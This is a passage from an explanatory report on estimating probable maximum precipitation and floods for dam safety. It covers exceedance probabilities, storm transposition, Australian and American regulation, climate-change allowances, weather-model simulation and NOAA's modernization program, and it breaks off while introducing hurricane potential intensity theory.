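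Patricio and Missov's result suggests why a fit from age 100 could give a negative ξ whether or not a limit exists, though they do not estimate a maximum lifespan. The fits from age 110 avoid much of that problem, but they include so few people that they cannot exclude a limit in the low 130s. Belzile and colleagues have the better argument about which data to use, but those data do not settle whether a limit exists.

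### Estimating an endpoint that is assumed to exist

Much recent work on endpoints assumes that one exists. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) deals with the largest error that a neural network can make, which is typically finite for mathematical reasons. Standard methods often fail to return a negative ξ even then, so the paper derives an estimator that is always negative. This is sensible when a limit is already known to exist, but applied to rainfall, the estimator would imply a finite maximum whatever the gauges had recorded.

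Estimates of a negative ξ can be unstable in small samples, so *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) uses a different estimator of the endpoint. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) estimates how fast a human could run 100 meters. It assumes that speed has a finite limit and allows for differences between athletes, which typically makes the confidence interval much narrower. Better estimators like these can locate a limit more accurately, but they are not evidence that the limit exists.

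*Orthogonal parametrisations of Extreme-Value distributions* (2026) considers the case where the upper bound comes from physics, as some researchers have proposed for extreme heat. The GEV distribution then has two unknown parameters instead of three. For instance, if the physical bound at the hypothetical gauge were 350 mm, estimates of μ = 50 and σ = 15 would fix ξ at −0.05. Researchers would then use the gauge record to estimate how often rainfall comes near the bound, and the reliability of the bound would depend on the physics used to derive it.

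## How likely is a probable maximum flood in any year, and should a probability replace it?

Storms can exceed a published PMP estimate, so every estimate has an annual exceedance probability (AEP), whether or not anyone has calculated it. This probability applies to the estimate, not to the physical upper bound. Nathan (1998), in *Australian Rainfall and Runoff 1998, Revision of Book VI*, a draft of Australia's national flood guideline, admits that attaching a probability to a maximum is inconsistent.

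The AEP therefore depends on how meteorologists made the estimate. *What is the PMF?* (Nathan, 2021) describes how they once maximized storms from a few local gauges and later included storms from much wider regions. A PMP based on a few local storms is usually lower, so storms exceed it more often. Two PMP estimates for the same basin can have AEPs that differ by orders of magnitude.

### Extending the rainfall curve to the PMP

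The most direct method is to fit a curve of rainfall depth against AEP, extend it to the PMP and read off the probability. One gauge has far too few years of readings for this, so hydrologists use regional frequency analysis, which pools readings from places with similar extreme rainfall after adjusting for differences in scale. Schaefer introduced ways of applying it to PMP in 1994. Studies for individual American dams now usually cover rain lasting 24 to 72 hours and AEPs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, according to the National Academies.

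The result depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ, which determines whether the curve has an upper limit. For example, the hypothetical gauge from the discussion of endpoints, with μ = 50 mm and σ = 15 mm, might have a published PMP of 200 mm.

| Shape ξ | AEP of the 200 mm PMP |
|---|---|
| +0.1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| −0.05 | about 1 in a million |
| −0.1 | zero |

Fifty years of readings at one gauge are not enough to distinguish between these answers. Pooling many gauges narrows the range, but how far depends partly on the statistical method. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Research to Develop Guidance on Extreme Precipitation Frequency Estimates in Orographic Regions*, published in March 2026, tried two methods of estimating uncertainty in the Tennessee Valley. Bureau of Reclamation staff sorted the valley's gauges into 14 groups and fitted GEV distributions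 to each. One method used resampling, and the other, a Bayesian method, calculated a probability distribution for every parameter. The resampling method consistently gave narrower ranges from the same rainfall data. The study did not focus on uncertainty about whether the GEV distribution is the right curve.

In western United States basins where the largest storms are atmospheric rivers and broad cyclones, estimates of the AEP of PMP range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. For the 555 square miles above Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the average estimate is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 21,000. That is roughly a 0.5 percent chance in a century, but the uncertainty in the annual figure spans nearly three orders of magnitude. *Methods to Estimate the Annual Exceedance Probability* (Kappel and Hulstrand, 2016) puts the AEP of one-day PMP between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million for three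 sub-basins of the Catawba River in the Carolinas.

Most such estimates are for large basins and storms lasting at least a day. The National Academies consider rain gauge records unsuitable for estimating how often shorter storms reach PMP, because too few gauges record hourly rain. Short storms matter most in small basins, which contain half of the high-hazard dams, so nobody has a reliable AEP for the PMP at a large share of American dams.

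### Moving storms at random

Another method, stochastic storm transposition, starts from the storm catalog. In a PMP study, a meteorologist who judges that a storm could have hit a basin places it there. In stochastic storm transposition, a computer picks recorded storms and moves them to random positions across the region, many thousands of times, and counts how often the basin receives a given depth of rain. In *Six Decades of Rainfall and Flood Frequency Analysis Using Stochastic Storm Transposition*, Wright, Yu and England write that hydrologists developed the technique as a probabilistic alternative to PMP.

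Nathan separates the AEP into the chance that an extreme storm occurs somewhere in the region and the chance that it hits the basin. Suppose a storm big enough to produce the PMP occurs in the region once in 500 years on average, and 1 in 100 random positions would put enough of its rain on the basin. The AEP is then 1/500 × 1/100, or 1 in 50,000. A full calculation repeats this for storms of different sizes and adds up the results. A large basin is easier to hit, so Nathan expects PMP to be more likely over large basins than small ones.

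The method still needs a boundary for the region, which reopens the old arguments about whether storms can cross mountains. Nathan, Jordan and colleagues therefore developed a second, largely independent method, which combines frequency curves for rain at a point with a statistical relationship between point rainfall and average rainfall over a basin. They applied both methods to basins of 3,550 and 15,280 square kilometers in inland southern Australia. Comparing the results provides at least some check on an estimate that rainfall records are far too short to test.

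Stochastic storm transposition, which moves recorded storms to new locations, also cannot produce a new kind of storm. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) introduces StormGen, an AI model that generates new storms hour by hour after training on a decade of rainfall in southeast Texas. StormGen produced close counterparts for 45 percent of the most severe 2 percent of reference storms, compared with 3 percent for transposition. The gap may be smaller for PMP catalogs because they cover far more than a decade. An engineer still cannot determine how often a storm of PMP size arrives from a more varied set of storms alone.

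### A probability from the size of the basin

Australian engineers can read an AEP for the PMP from a curve that depends only on basin area. Laurenson and Kuczera recommended the curve in the late 1990s after reviewing a set of values from 1984, a test on 1,700 square kilometers near Sydney, and an extrapolation from rainfall data. Nathan reports that they considered the extrapolation more reliable but kept the 1984 values because those were similar, slightly more conservative, and already in use.

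They gave a 75 percent chance that the true AEP lies within a factor of 10 of the curve, and treated a factor of 100 either way as the outer limit. They also recommended that a risk analysis use the whole range, weighting each possible AEP by its probability. If the curve gives 1 in a million, for example, the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. It can be split into four bands, each covering a factor of 10, with probabilities of 12.5, 37.5, 37.5 and 12.5 percent. If each band is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the average AEP is about 1 in 190,000, five times the best estimate. Most of that average comes from the 12.5 percent chance that the true AEP is at least 10 times the best estimate.

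Laurenson and Kuczera concluded that there was "no conceptually sound, defensible basis" for a recommendation and called theirs interim. The 2019 edition of the guideline still recommends the curve. Stuart and Hughes (2022), in *Atmospheric Rivers, Cyclones and Extreme Flood Estimation*, point out that dam upgrade programs use this interim advice. Australian Rainfall and Runoff's *Probabilities of a PMF*, on the guideline's website, lists a project to replace the advice with something defensible and marks it "Not funded".

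Stuart and Hughes work for SunWater, which operates Burdekin Falls Dam in Queensland. The dam's basin covers 114,770 square kilometers, slightly more than the largest area on the curve. Extending the curve to that area gives the PMP an AEP of 1 in 10,000. SunWater estimated that a dam failure would put 87 people at risk, and Roberts, McGuinness and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling the probable maximum precipitation for large catchments*, read the state's guidelines as requiring a design event of 1 in a million. A spillway that could just pass the flood from the PMP would miss that target by a factor of 100, and the guidelines included no method for calculating a larger storm.

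Roberts and colleagues fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to 122 tropical storms, using the volume of rain each could have dropped on a basin the size of the Burdekin. In that fit, the dam's PMP was roughly a 1-in-529-year event somewhere in the tropical region. About one in ten of the storms had affected the Burdekin basin, so the PMP would be roughly a 1-in-5,000-year event there. The million-year volume for the basin was 81.5 cubic kilometers, compared with 65.5 for the PMP, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 62.7 to 191.9. The estimates are also less reliable because they come from a list of notable storms rather than a complete record.

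In later studies, however, hydrologists applied storm transposition and the regression method to seven basins in northern Australia and estimated that the PMP was rarer than the area curve indicates, particularly for basins above 10,000 square kilometers. Some dam owners have used these estimates to plan upgrades.

### Why the flood is usually rarer than the rain

Knowing the exact AEP of the rain would not be enough to determine the AEP of the flood. Ball, Babister and colleagues (2019) note in *Fundamental Issues* that the same rain can cause a very large flood on wet ground and little or no runoff on dry ground. The flood also depends on snow on the ground, the reservoir level when the storm begins, and the timing of the heaviest rain, each of which has its own probabilities.

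To calculate a PMF, engineers assume that the PMP coincides with other severe conditions, such as soaked ground and a full reservoir. Suppose the ground is soaked in 1 of 5 great storms, the reservoir is full in 1 of 4, and the rain comes in its most damaging order in 1 of 5. If these conditions are independent, all three coincide in 1 of 100 great storms. If the PMP has an AEP of 1 in 100,000, the whole combination has an annual probability of 1 in 10 million. But a wet season both soaks the ground and fills reservoirs, so multiplying the separate chances probably makes the combination look too rare.

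Multiplying also leaves out other routes to the same flood, such as even heavier rain on drier ground. The law of total probability includes them all. If the ranges R₁, R₂ and so on cover every possible value of the year's largest rainfall, the chance that the flood peak Q exceeds some flow q is

$$P(Q > q) = \sum_i P(R_i) \times P(Q > q \mid R_i)$$

The last term is the chance of exceeding q if the rainfall is in that range, given how the other conditions vary. For example, a hypothetical basin has a PMP of 600 mm with an AEP of 1 in 100,000, and a PMF of 14,000 cubic meters per second.

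| Largest rainfall of the year | Annual probability | Chance of a peak above 10,000 m³/s | Chance of a peak above 14,000 m³/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 mm | 999,950 in a million | 0 | 0 |
| 500–600 mm | 40 in a million | 6% | 0 |
| 600–700 mm | 9 in a million | 75% | 2% |
| Over 700 mm | 1 in a million | 85% | 20% |

For the lower flow, the sum is 40 × 0.06 + 9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.85 = 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000, the same as for the PMP. For the PMF, it is 9 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.38 in a million, or about 1 in 2.6 million, which makes the PMF 26 times rarer than the PMP.

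Australian guidance calls the flood with the same AEP as the PMP the "PMP flood". This flood is always smaller than the PMF. Nathan recommends using the PMP flood for risk assessments and considers the PMF adequate for checking the upper limit of flooding in emergency planning. An owner who confused the two would assign the PMP's AEP to the PMF, a much larger flood, and overstate the risk.

Engineers have traditionally estimated the PMP flood by choosing typical conditions and assuming that the flood is as likely as the rain. Nathan's *Australian Methods for Estimating Large to Extreme Floods* describes a more thorough alternative, Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws the season, soil conditions, reservoir level and storm pattern at random, calculates the flood, and repeats this many times to estimate the percentages that the table assumes. Those percentages can differ greatly between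 basins. For example, where rain falls on deep snow, meltwater could add enough water for a storm well below the PMP to threaten a dam.

### Defining the maximum by its probability

The 2024 committee of the National Academies proposed redefining PMP as the depth of rain, for a given duration, location and area, that has an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded in a specified climate period. This definition drops the upper bound and allows the value to change with the climate. The committee expects weather models to produce the estimates eventually.

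The definition gives no number for "extremely low." The committee left that to national guidance from federal and state agencies, because it depends on how much risk society will accept, and allowed the probability to vary with location, duration and area. The National Academies warned against using an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000 for every high-hazard dam, since the public would probably not accept the roughly two catastrophic failures a year that could result. A probability of 1 in 100,000 would mean about one failure every six years, and 1 in a million about one every 60 years. These figures assume that any flood larger than the one with the chosen probability destroys the dam. Some dams would survive such a flood, but others will fail for reasons unrelated to flooding.

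The committee also wants agencies to calculate the AEPs of updated conventional PMP estimates and use them as a guide when choosing the new probability. This avoids sudden large changes in PMP, which could undermine confidence in the new method, but it also bases the new standard partly on the inconsistent conventional estimates. That is reasonable for a transition, but agencies would still have to justify the resulting risk to people living below the dams.

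### How much risk is tolerable?

In risk-informed dam safety, engineers estimate the annual probability of each way a dam could fail and the number of people each failure would kill. They compare the results with a tolerable-risk limit, which becomes stricter as the number of deaths rises. If a regulator tolerates an average of one death per 1,000 years from a dam, a failure that would kill 10 people can have an annual probability of at most 1 in 10,000. For a failure that would kill 1,000, the limit is 1 in a million.

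No single design flood can satisfy such a rule at every dam. The National Academies plot four example dams against a federal guideline of this kind; two have tolerable risks and two do not, and the design flood needed differs among them. For some dams a flood well below the PMF would be enough, while for others, such as Burdekin Falls, even the PMP may be too small. Even if a dam meets the limit, Queensland's guidelines can require further reductions until the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable".

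### The case for a fixed standard

Equal protection is one argument for keeping the PMF as the standard, but the PMF provides it poorly because the AEP of PMP varies by a factor of about 1,000 between western basins. The argument is that under a tolerable-risk limit, a family living alone below a dam may face a greater chance of a failure than families in a town, simply because it has fewer neighbors. A single rule for all high-hazard dams avoids this. Setting the same stated probability for every dam, or capping the risk to any one person, would protect people more equally than the PMF does.

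A fixed standard is also simpler to enforce. An inspector can check whether a spillway passes a published PMF, and a court can understand the answer. With a probability limit, the owner's expert and the regulator's expert may produce estimates that differ by a factor of 100, and both estimates may be reasonable given the uncertainty. At the hypothetical gauge, changing ξ from 0 to −0.05 cuts the estimated probability of the PMP by a factor of nearly 50, although the dam itself hasn't changed. Experts dispute PMP estimates too, as they did over where the Smethport storm could have occurred, but once a state has adopted a value, everyone uses it. A regulator could get much of this benefit by publishing official rainfall depths for a chosen AEP.

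The strongest objection to using probabilities is that nobody can check them. Rainfall records cover tens to hundreds of years, while PMP storms have return periods of 10,000 to 10 million years. NOAA says its national rainfall frequency estimates are not intended for use beyond the 1,000-year level. Regional frequency analysis also cannot account for a changing climate. An engineer might reasonably prefer to design for a large, conservative storm than to rely on a probability such as 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, which looks far more precise than it is.

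But the PMF comes from the same short records, and leaving out its probability does not make it safer. The uncertainty is a good reason to report the AEP as a range and not to approve a dam merely because its estimated risk is just below the limit. Probabilities are more useful for deciding which dam to repair first, since an error that affects every estimate in a region similarly may not change how the dams rank. For small basins, where even the ranking is doubtful, a fixed design storm is still the more practical rule.

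### What regulators use

The main federal dam agencies now combine the two approaches. According to the National Academies, the Bureau of Reclamation, the Army Corps of Engineers, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the states of Washington and California have all moved to risk-informed decisions instead of relying solely on PMP and PMF. Regional rainfall studies have informed safety assessments of some of the country's largest dams, including Shasta and Friant in California. But the PMF is still the default for high-hazard dams in FEMA's 2013 guidance.

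For nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 report offers license applicants methods for estimating rainfall with annual exceedance probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The report is contractor research and sets no binding requirement. It uses PMP in the old sense, as a single value with no stated frequency, and notes that many engineering projects still rely on PMP.

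Australia has gone further, and its flood guideline has included annual exceedance probabilities for the probable maximum precipitation itself since 1987. Ball and colleagues describe a strong move there from fixed flood standards to risk-based decisions. Existing dams in Queensland must comply with the state's guidelines by 2035.

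## How does a warming climate change the maximum, and can weather models calculate it?

Engineers who upgrade a Queensland dam by 2035 will expect it to last for many decades, and the air above it will probably become warmer and moister in that time. The dam's published PMP is based on past storms and dew points. If warming increases the amount of rain a storm can drop, an estimate that was sound in the 1990s can become too low.

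### Seven percent per degree

Water molecules constantly escape from a wet surface into the air and return to it. Warming speeds up the escape, so more vapor collects before the two flows balance, at which point the air is saturated. The Clausius-Clapeyron equation gives the rate at which the vapor pressure at saturation, $e_s$, rises with the absolute temperature T:

$$\frac{1}{e_s}\frac{de_s}{dT} = \frac{L}{R_v T^2}$$

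L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, about 2.5 million joules, and $R_v$ is the gas constant for water vapor, 461 joules per kilogram per degree. The rate is 7.3 percent per degree Celsius at the freezing point and 6.0 percent at 27°C, and meteorologists usually round it to 7 percent. The increases compound, so three degrees of warming give about 22 percent more vapor (1.07³ = 1.225).

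With moisture maximization, this increase also raises the PMP. The hypothetical storm used earlier dropped 500 mm of rain from air with 60 mm of precipitable water, in a place where the maximum was 75 mm. The storm's moisture stays at 60 mm because the storm has already happened, but three degrees of warming raise the maximum to about 92 mm. The ratio therefore rises from 1.25 to 1.53, and the maximized rainfall from 625 to 766 mm. An analyst who applied the usual cap of 1.5 would report 750 mm, and further warming would not raise that figure.

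The real increase could be larger or smaller than 22 percent. Analysts estimate precipitable water from the dew point at the surface. In a saturated column, the upper layers warm more than the surface, so one degree of dew point adds about 9 percent to precipitable water, and three degrees add about 30 percent. But relative humidity near the ground tends to fall over land as the climate warms, so dew points there may rise more slowly than temperatures.

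*Probable maximum precipitation and climate change* (2013) projected that maximum water vapor over the continental United States would rise by roughly 20 to 30 percent by 2071–2100 if emissions stayed high. A National Academies committee cites several studies that found moisture extremes already rising across the country, while the maps used in PMP work assume no trend. The committee thinks that maximizing old storms with maps of the present climate would account for most of the effect of warming so far.

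### Rain does not simply follow moisture

A warmer atmosphere supplies storms with more vapor and also changes how they behave. Extra condensation releases more heat, which makes the air rise faster. Drier air near the ground can delay thunderstorms, letting more energy build up before they form. But the upper atmosphere warms faster than the surface, which makes the air more stable and weakens the rain. Warming may also change the share of condensed water that reaches the ground. In atmospheric rivers that cross mountains, warming may shift the heaviest rain downwind, so that rain increases by a larger percentage on the sheltered slope than on the exposed one.

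For short, intense storms, the strengthening effects seem to outweigh the weakening ones. One-hour rainfall extremes increase by 1.5 to 2 times the percentage increase in moisture, which implies about 10 to 14 percent per degree. In 2024, after a review of published research, Australian Rainfall and Runoff adopted increases of 8 percent per degree for storms of 24 hours or longer and 15 percent for storms of an hour or less. The ranges behind those figures were wide, at 2 to 15 percent and 7 to 28 percent respectively. An increase of 15 percent per degree compounds to 52 percent over three degrees of warming.

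Estimates of how warming changes extreme rainfall depend heavily on statistical choices. In September 2021, the remnants of Hurricane Ida dropped 88.1 mm of rain on New York's Central Park in an hour, about twice what the city's storm drains are built to carry. In a 2024 paper in NOAA's *Project Accomplishments*, Mossel and colleagues projected that the risk of such an hour would be 4 to 52 times higher than in an unchanging climate. Part of that spread comes from how they measured warming. The projected risk was more than twice as high when they used cooling degree days, a measure of how much and how often it is hot, as when they used average temperature.

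An hour like that is still well below PMP, and nobody knows the rate for storms of PMP size. They are too rare for observers to compare those of a cooler decade with those of a warmer one. Theory, observations and models all suggest that the rate rises as rainfall becomes more extreme, so the National Academies call a uniform 7 percent "likely a conservative starting point". (In dam engineering, "conservative" normally means erring on the side of safety. Here it means that the allowance is probably too small.)

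### Projections for Australian dams

In *The Impact of Climate Change on Operational Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimates*, Visser, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculated how warming would change the estimates from Australia's existing PMP methods. The key input is the maximum persisting dew point, the highest value that the dew point stays at or above for a set number of hours. According to their university, UNSW in Sydney, the team reanalyzed the weather records and added about 20 years of data that the official estimates had left out. To estimate future changes, they used CMIP6, an international collection of climate model simulations.

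An Australian study found that PMP estimates had already risen over the past 60 years. It projected that estimates for 546 large dams would rise by a further 14 to 38 percent on average by 2100, depending on emissions. With the lowest emissions, the projected average increase across Australia was 13 percent. If each degree of dew point adds 9 percent to the estimate, a 38 percent increase corresponds to a dew point rise of about 3.7 degrees.

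This is good evidence that the official figures are out of date by their own method. It is weaker as a forecast of rain, because the projected increase comes from atmospheric moisture, while moisture maximization still takes the strength of rising air from past storms. If short storms do intensify faster than moisture increases, the projection is too low for small basins. The averages are also a poor guide to any one dam, so UNSW's researchers declined to make a general recommendation about upgrades.

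Upgrades can be very large. Studies in the 1980s showed that the spillway at Warragamba Dam, which supplies Sydney, was too small. Engineers then raised the wall by 5.1 meters and built a second spillway with a capacity of 18,000 cubic meters per second, compared with 10,000 for the original.

### Allowances in the rules

Rory Nathan, a co-author of the Australian study, said in 2022 that no country had yet changed its operational PMP procedures to account for climate change. But since 2020, Colorado's dam safety rules have required engineers to increase extreme rainfall depths by 7 percent to allow for warming up to 2070. Under simple scaling, that increase corresponds to one degree of warming. Australia's 2024 rates don't assume a fixed amount of warming, so engineers can apply them to the temperature rise expected over a dam's life.

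Applying an allowance to floods takes more work because warming also changes how wet the ground is when a storm arrives. Ho, O'Shea and colleagues (2025) note in *The impact of climate change on dam overtopping floods in Australia* that few studies had tried to include climate change in estimates of these floods.

The National Academies recommend a similar allowance in the United States until something better is available:

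$$\text{PMP}_{\text{future}} = \text{PMP}_{\text{present}} \times (1 + \alpha)^{\Delta T}$$

Here α is the fractional increase in extreme rainfall per degree of warming, and ΔT is the warming. Both have to refer to the same temperature, either global or regional. Suppose rainfall rises by 22 percent while the globe warms by three degrees and the region around a dam warms by four. The rate is then 7 percent per degree of global warming, but only about 5 percent per degree of regional warming. Combining the global rate with the regional warming would give an increase of 31 percent instead of 22.

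The committee would prefer to take α for each region from weather models, because a model can include the changes in ascent that a moisture factor leaves out.

### Running a storm again

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and water move between them, using the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. If the boxes are 1 to 5 km wide, the model can directly simulate the rising air in a thunderstorm, which coarser climate models can only approximate. It can then calculate how moisture affects the rising air and how hills affect the rain, without separate adjustment factors for either.

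Researchers can start by re-simulating a storm from the catalog. They give a weather model a reconstruction of the weather at the time and run it repeatedly with slightly different starting conditions. The simulated storm should have about the right size, pattern and depth of rain, but its location and timing need not be exact. In 2022 Mahoney and colleagues showed that models can reproduce some of the storms that control PMP, particularly atmospheric rivers that drop their rain on mountains. Models failed to reproduce other storms, and short bursts over small areas are especially difficult. The National Academies count Smethport and D'Hanis, which control short-duration PMP over large regions, among the challenging cases.

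Once a simulation matches the original storm, researchers can try to make the storm produce more rain. Mure-Ravaud traces the usual method for atmospheric rivers to Ohara and colleagues, who in 2011 set the air entering the modeled region to 100 percent relative humidity and shifted all the starting data towards the basin of interest. Later researchers saturated only the air along the atmospheric river's path, to keep the storm realistic. Saturated air does not always produce the most rain, so Toride and colleagues argued for testing different changes in moisture instead of choosing the largest.

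Shifting the whole field of data can put ocean winds over land, where winds are normally weaker. Some teams limit the shift to 1 degree of longitude and 5 degrees of latitude, but those limits are arbitrary and do not guarantee a physically consistent storm.

The same technique can estimate how a historical storm would respond to warming. Researchers add the temperature and moisture changes projected by climate models to the starting data, rerun the simulation and compare the rainfall. This is probably the most direct way to estimate α for storms of PMP size, if the model can reproduce the original storm.

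### Using forecasts that did not come true

In all these experiments, researchers change a storm by hand. In a 2026 paper, Mure-Ravaud instead looked for versions of a storm that a forecasting model had already produced without such changes. A series of six atmospheric rivers reached the American West Coast between 20 and 29 October 2021. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had issued 51 forecasts at each start time, differing slightly in initial conditions and model physics. Mure-Ravaud took the forecasts from 43 start times, which gave 43 × 51 = 2,193 alternative versions of the same stretch of weather without any extra computing. In an earlier project on a cluster of thunderstorms, producing 135 versions had taken weeks on several high-performance computers.

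The heaviest observed rain fell in northern California, far south of the target basins. The Willamette basin in Oregon is about 6 degrees of latitude farther north, and the Nass basin in British Columbia about 16. For each basin, Mure-Ravaud chose the forecast with the most rain in 24 hours, simulated it again with grid cells 4 km wide, and then shifted the starting data by up to half a degree to center the storm.

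| Basin | Area | Wettest 24 hours, unshifted | After the small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willamette | about 11,500 square miles | 104 mm | 119 mm |
| Nass | about 8,000 square miles | 90 mm | 98 mm |

The two chosen forecasts began at the same hour on 17 October, but by 28 October one had an intense atmospheric river over Oregon and the other had one over British Columbia. The atmosphere could evidently have taken either course from nearly the same starting point. This result justifies moving a storm 1,000 miles better than a meteorologist's opinion that it could have happened there.

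The depths themselves are less useful. Both come from one series of storms, with no attempt to increase the moisture, so neither is an estimate of PMP. The largest values occurred at the edge or corner of the permitted shifts, which suggests a wider search would have found more rain. The forecasting model also underestimated the most intense rain in the real event. Mure-Ravaud used that model's rainfall to pick the two forecasts, so the selection may have missed a version that would have been wetter in the finer simulation.

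The 2,193 forecasts cannot provide an annual probability either, because they all start from the weather of one October. The share of them that brought heavy rain to Oregon applies only to what could have followed from that weather.

### How many years to simulate

To estimate a probability, researchers have to simulate ordinary weather for a very long time and let extreme storms arise on their own. The National Academies recommend that NOAA eventually do this with a large ensemble, which is a set of many runs of the same climate that start with small random differences and soon develop different weather. Each run would last at least 30 years. The ensemble would use several models, with grid boxes a few kilometers wide or smaller, and cover both past and future climates. Analysts could then find the precipitation depth with an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 1,000 by counting. For rarer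 depths, they would fit a curve to the values above a high threshold.

As an illustration, the committee calculates how much data would bring the standard error below 12.5 percent of the estimated depth, so that the 95 percent confidence interval is no wider than half the estimate. The amount depends on the shape parameter ξ. For the hypothetical gauge with ξ = +0.1, the standard formulas show that estimating the million-year depth this precisely would require about 2,000 yearly maxima. Estimating an upper bound, where one exists, would require far more data.

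But yearly maxima include too many ordinary storms, so the committee wants a higher threshold. If rain exceeds that threshold once in ten years on average, 2,000 exceedances would take 20,000 simulated years, or 667 runs of 30 years. No national program has come close to simulating that many years at a resolution of a few kilometers. One proposed shortcut is to search large sets of coarse climate simulations for weather patterns that could produce a great storm, use those simulations to estimate the probability, and then simulate only the selected patterns in detail to calculate the rainfall.

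Researchers can also check conventional PMP estimates against existing ensembles of climate simulations. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* compares them with the 3,000-year rainfall from a large ensemble. Estimates based on surface dew points were too high where dew points are low, and capping the moisture ratio at 2.0 brought them closer to the simulated value. Estimates based on measurements higher in the atmosphere were already close in most areas, and the paper takes this as a sign that they are reasonable. That conclusion is doubtful, because a PMP equal to the 3,000-year rainfall has about a 3 percent chance of being exceeded in a century, which is far too high for a dam above a town.

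### Models may fail in the storms that matter

Simulating more years reduces sampling error but not errors in the model itself. If a model produces 20 percent too little rain in its worst storms, its estimate will still be 20 percent too low after 20,000 simulated years. The National Academies therefore made the switch to models conditional on an evaluation project, which must show that the models produce extreme rain about as often as it really occurs, for each type of storm, and for the right physical reasons.

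Results so far are mixed. Bytheway and Mahoney (2026), in a paper that NOAA summarizes, examined CONUS404, a simulation of American weather with grid boxes 4 km wide. It reproduced the general climate of extreme rain fairly well but often got the pattern of rain in individual storms wrong. Misplaced storms may do little harm to a probability estimate if the errors average out. Too little rain is a more serious fault, and there are signs of it. Stovern and colleagues found that official American rainfall forecasts from 2012 to 2024 were least skillful inland in summer, when storms are small and forecasters often predicted too little rain. Small summer storms are the ones that threaten small basins. However, the forecasts involve human judgment as well as models, so they are only indirect evidence about the models.

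Testing a model at PMP magnitudes is even harder, because few storms that large have occurred since weather radar became widespread. Researchers could correct a model's output to match the observed 100-year rainfall, but this would not show whether the same correction would work for the million-year rainfall.

Machine-learned weather models can produce large ensembles with much less computing because they learn from past weather or detailed simulations and then generate new weather without solving the full equations. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that a 16-day forecast from AIGFS, one of the agency's AI models, needs only 0.3 percent of the computing of its conventional counterpart. The first version predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better at long range but their intensity less well. For PMP, the loss of accuracy in intensity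 matters more than the gain in tracks, because storms that are too weak distort the result while misplaced storms matter little in a large sample.

Paciorek and Cooley warned that their machine-learned program might produce extremes too rarely, and a National Academies committee has a similar concern. The committee sees such programs as a way to enlarge an ensemble of detailed simulations, provided that the programs produce storms of PMP size about as often as they should. A few decades of training data contain hardly any storms that large.

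### The American program and its deadline

The latest federal PMP study dates from 1999, according to NOAA. In the PRECIP Act of 2022, Congress told the agency to modernize the national estimates. The text on FindLaw requires NOAA to consult its partners on a plan to update the estimates within six years of the National Academies' report and at least every ten years after that. Each update must consider "non-stationarity", meaning that the climate changes. NOAA dates the report to 18 June 2024 and expects the first updated estimates by June 2030 "if fully funded", according to its *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*.

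The project's future funding is uncertain. The 2021 infrastructure law paid for the start of the work, but NOAA's *Modernizing PMP DRAFT Partnership Engagement Strategy* (2025) states that the project will need a new source of funds after September 2026. In an October 2026 update in *Project Updates*, project leader Mahoney (2026) thanked a support team whose time on the project had just ended, and did not announce new funding. Mahoney had also reported unexpected staff changes in 2025, during a government-wide review of programs.

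NOAA's public library of extreme storms doubled to 40 cases in 2026, but it starts in 1996, so it doesn't include the Smethport or D'Hanis storms. The Army Corps of Engineers is loading about 1,190 storms from the old federal reports into its own database. NOAA is also running detailed simulations on cloud computers and expects to finish the first complete run or generation by early to mid-2027, still far short of hundreds of runs.

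The law also required NOAA to publish national guidance on PMP methods within two years of the report, by June 2026. Mahoney's October update lists the project's recent products but does not mention the guidance.

Even with full funding, the models will probably not be ready for the first deadline in 2030. The National Academies expected improvements to the conventional methods within six years and the model-based approach in 10 to 15. The 2030 estimates are therefore likely to come from applying the old storm-based formula to better storm data and multiplying the result by an allowance for warming.

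## Does thermodynamics set a maximum wind speed for hurricanes?

A theory derived from basic physics sets an upper bound on wind speed in tropical cyclones, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons, but no such theory exists for rainfall. The bound, called potential intensity, depends on the state of the ocean and atmosphere. Attempts to calculate a maximum go back to 1951, according to *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021). The MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel developed the modern version of the theory in papers of 1986 and 1988. *Dissipative Heating and Hurricane Intensity* (Bister and Emanuel, 1998) added the heat that friction releases inside the storm.

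A meteorologist can calculate potential intensity from the temperature of the sea and the temperature and humidity of the air above it, without a list of past storms.

### A heat engine over warm water

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, releases some of it at a low temperature and turns the rest into motion. Emanuel treated a mature hurricane as a heat engine. Air spirals inward over the warm sea at a nearly constant temperature and picks up heat, mostly in the form of water vapor. It then rises through the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the calm center, where it expands and cools as the vapor condenses. At the top of the storm, the air flows outward and loses heat by radiation, then sinks back to the surface far from the center.

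Stronger wind evaporates more water, which supplies more heat and strengthens the wind. The heat supply is proportional to the wind speed, but the energy lost to friction is proportional to the cube of the wind speed, so the loss eventually matches the supply and the wind stops strengthening.

Let V be the wind speed near the surface, $T_s$ the sea temperature, and $T_o$ the temperature of the air flowing out at the top of the storm, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Enthalpy is the heat content of a kilogram of air, including the heat its vapor will release on condensing. Let k be the enthalpy of the air just above the sea, and k* the enthalpy of air saturated at the temperature of the sea surface. The dimensionless coefficients $C_k$ and $C_D$ measure how readily heat and momentum, respectively, pass between sea and air.

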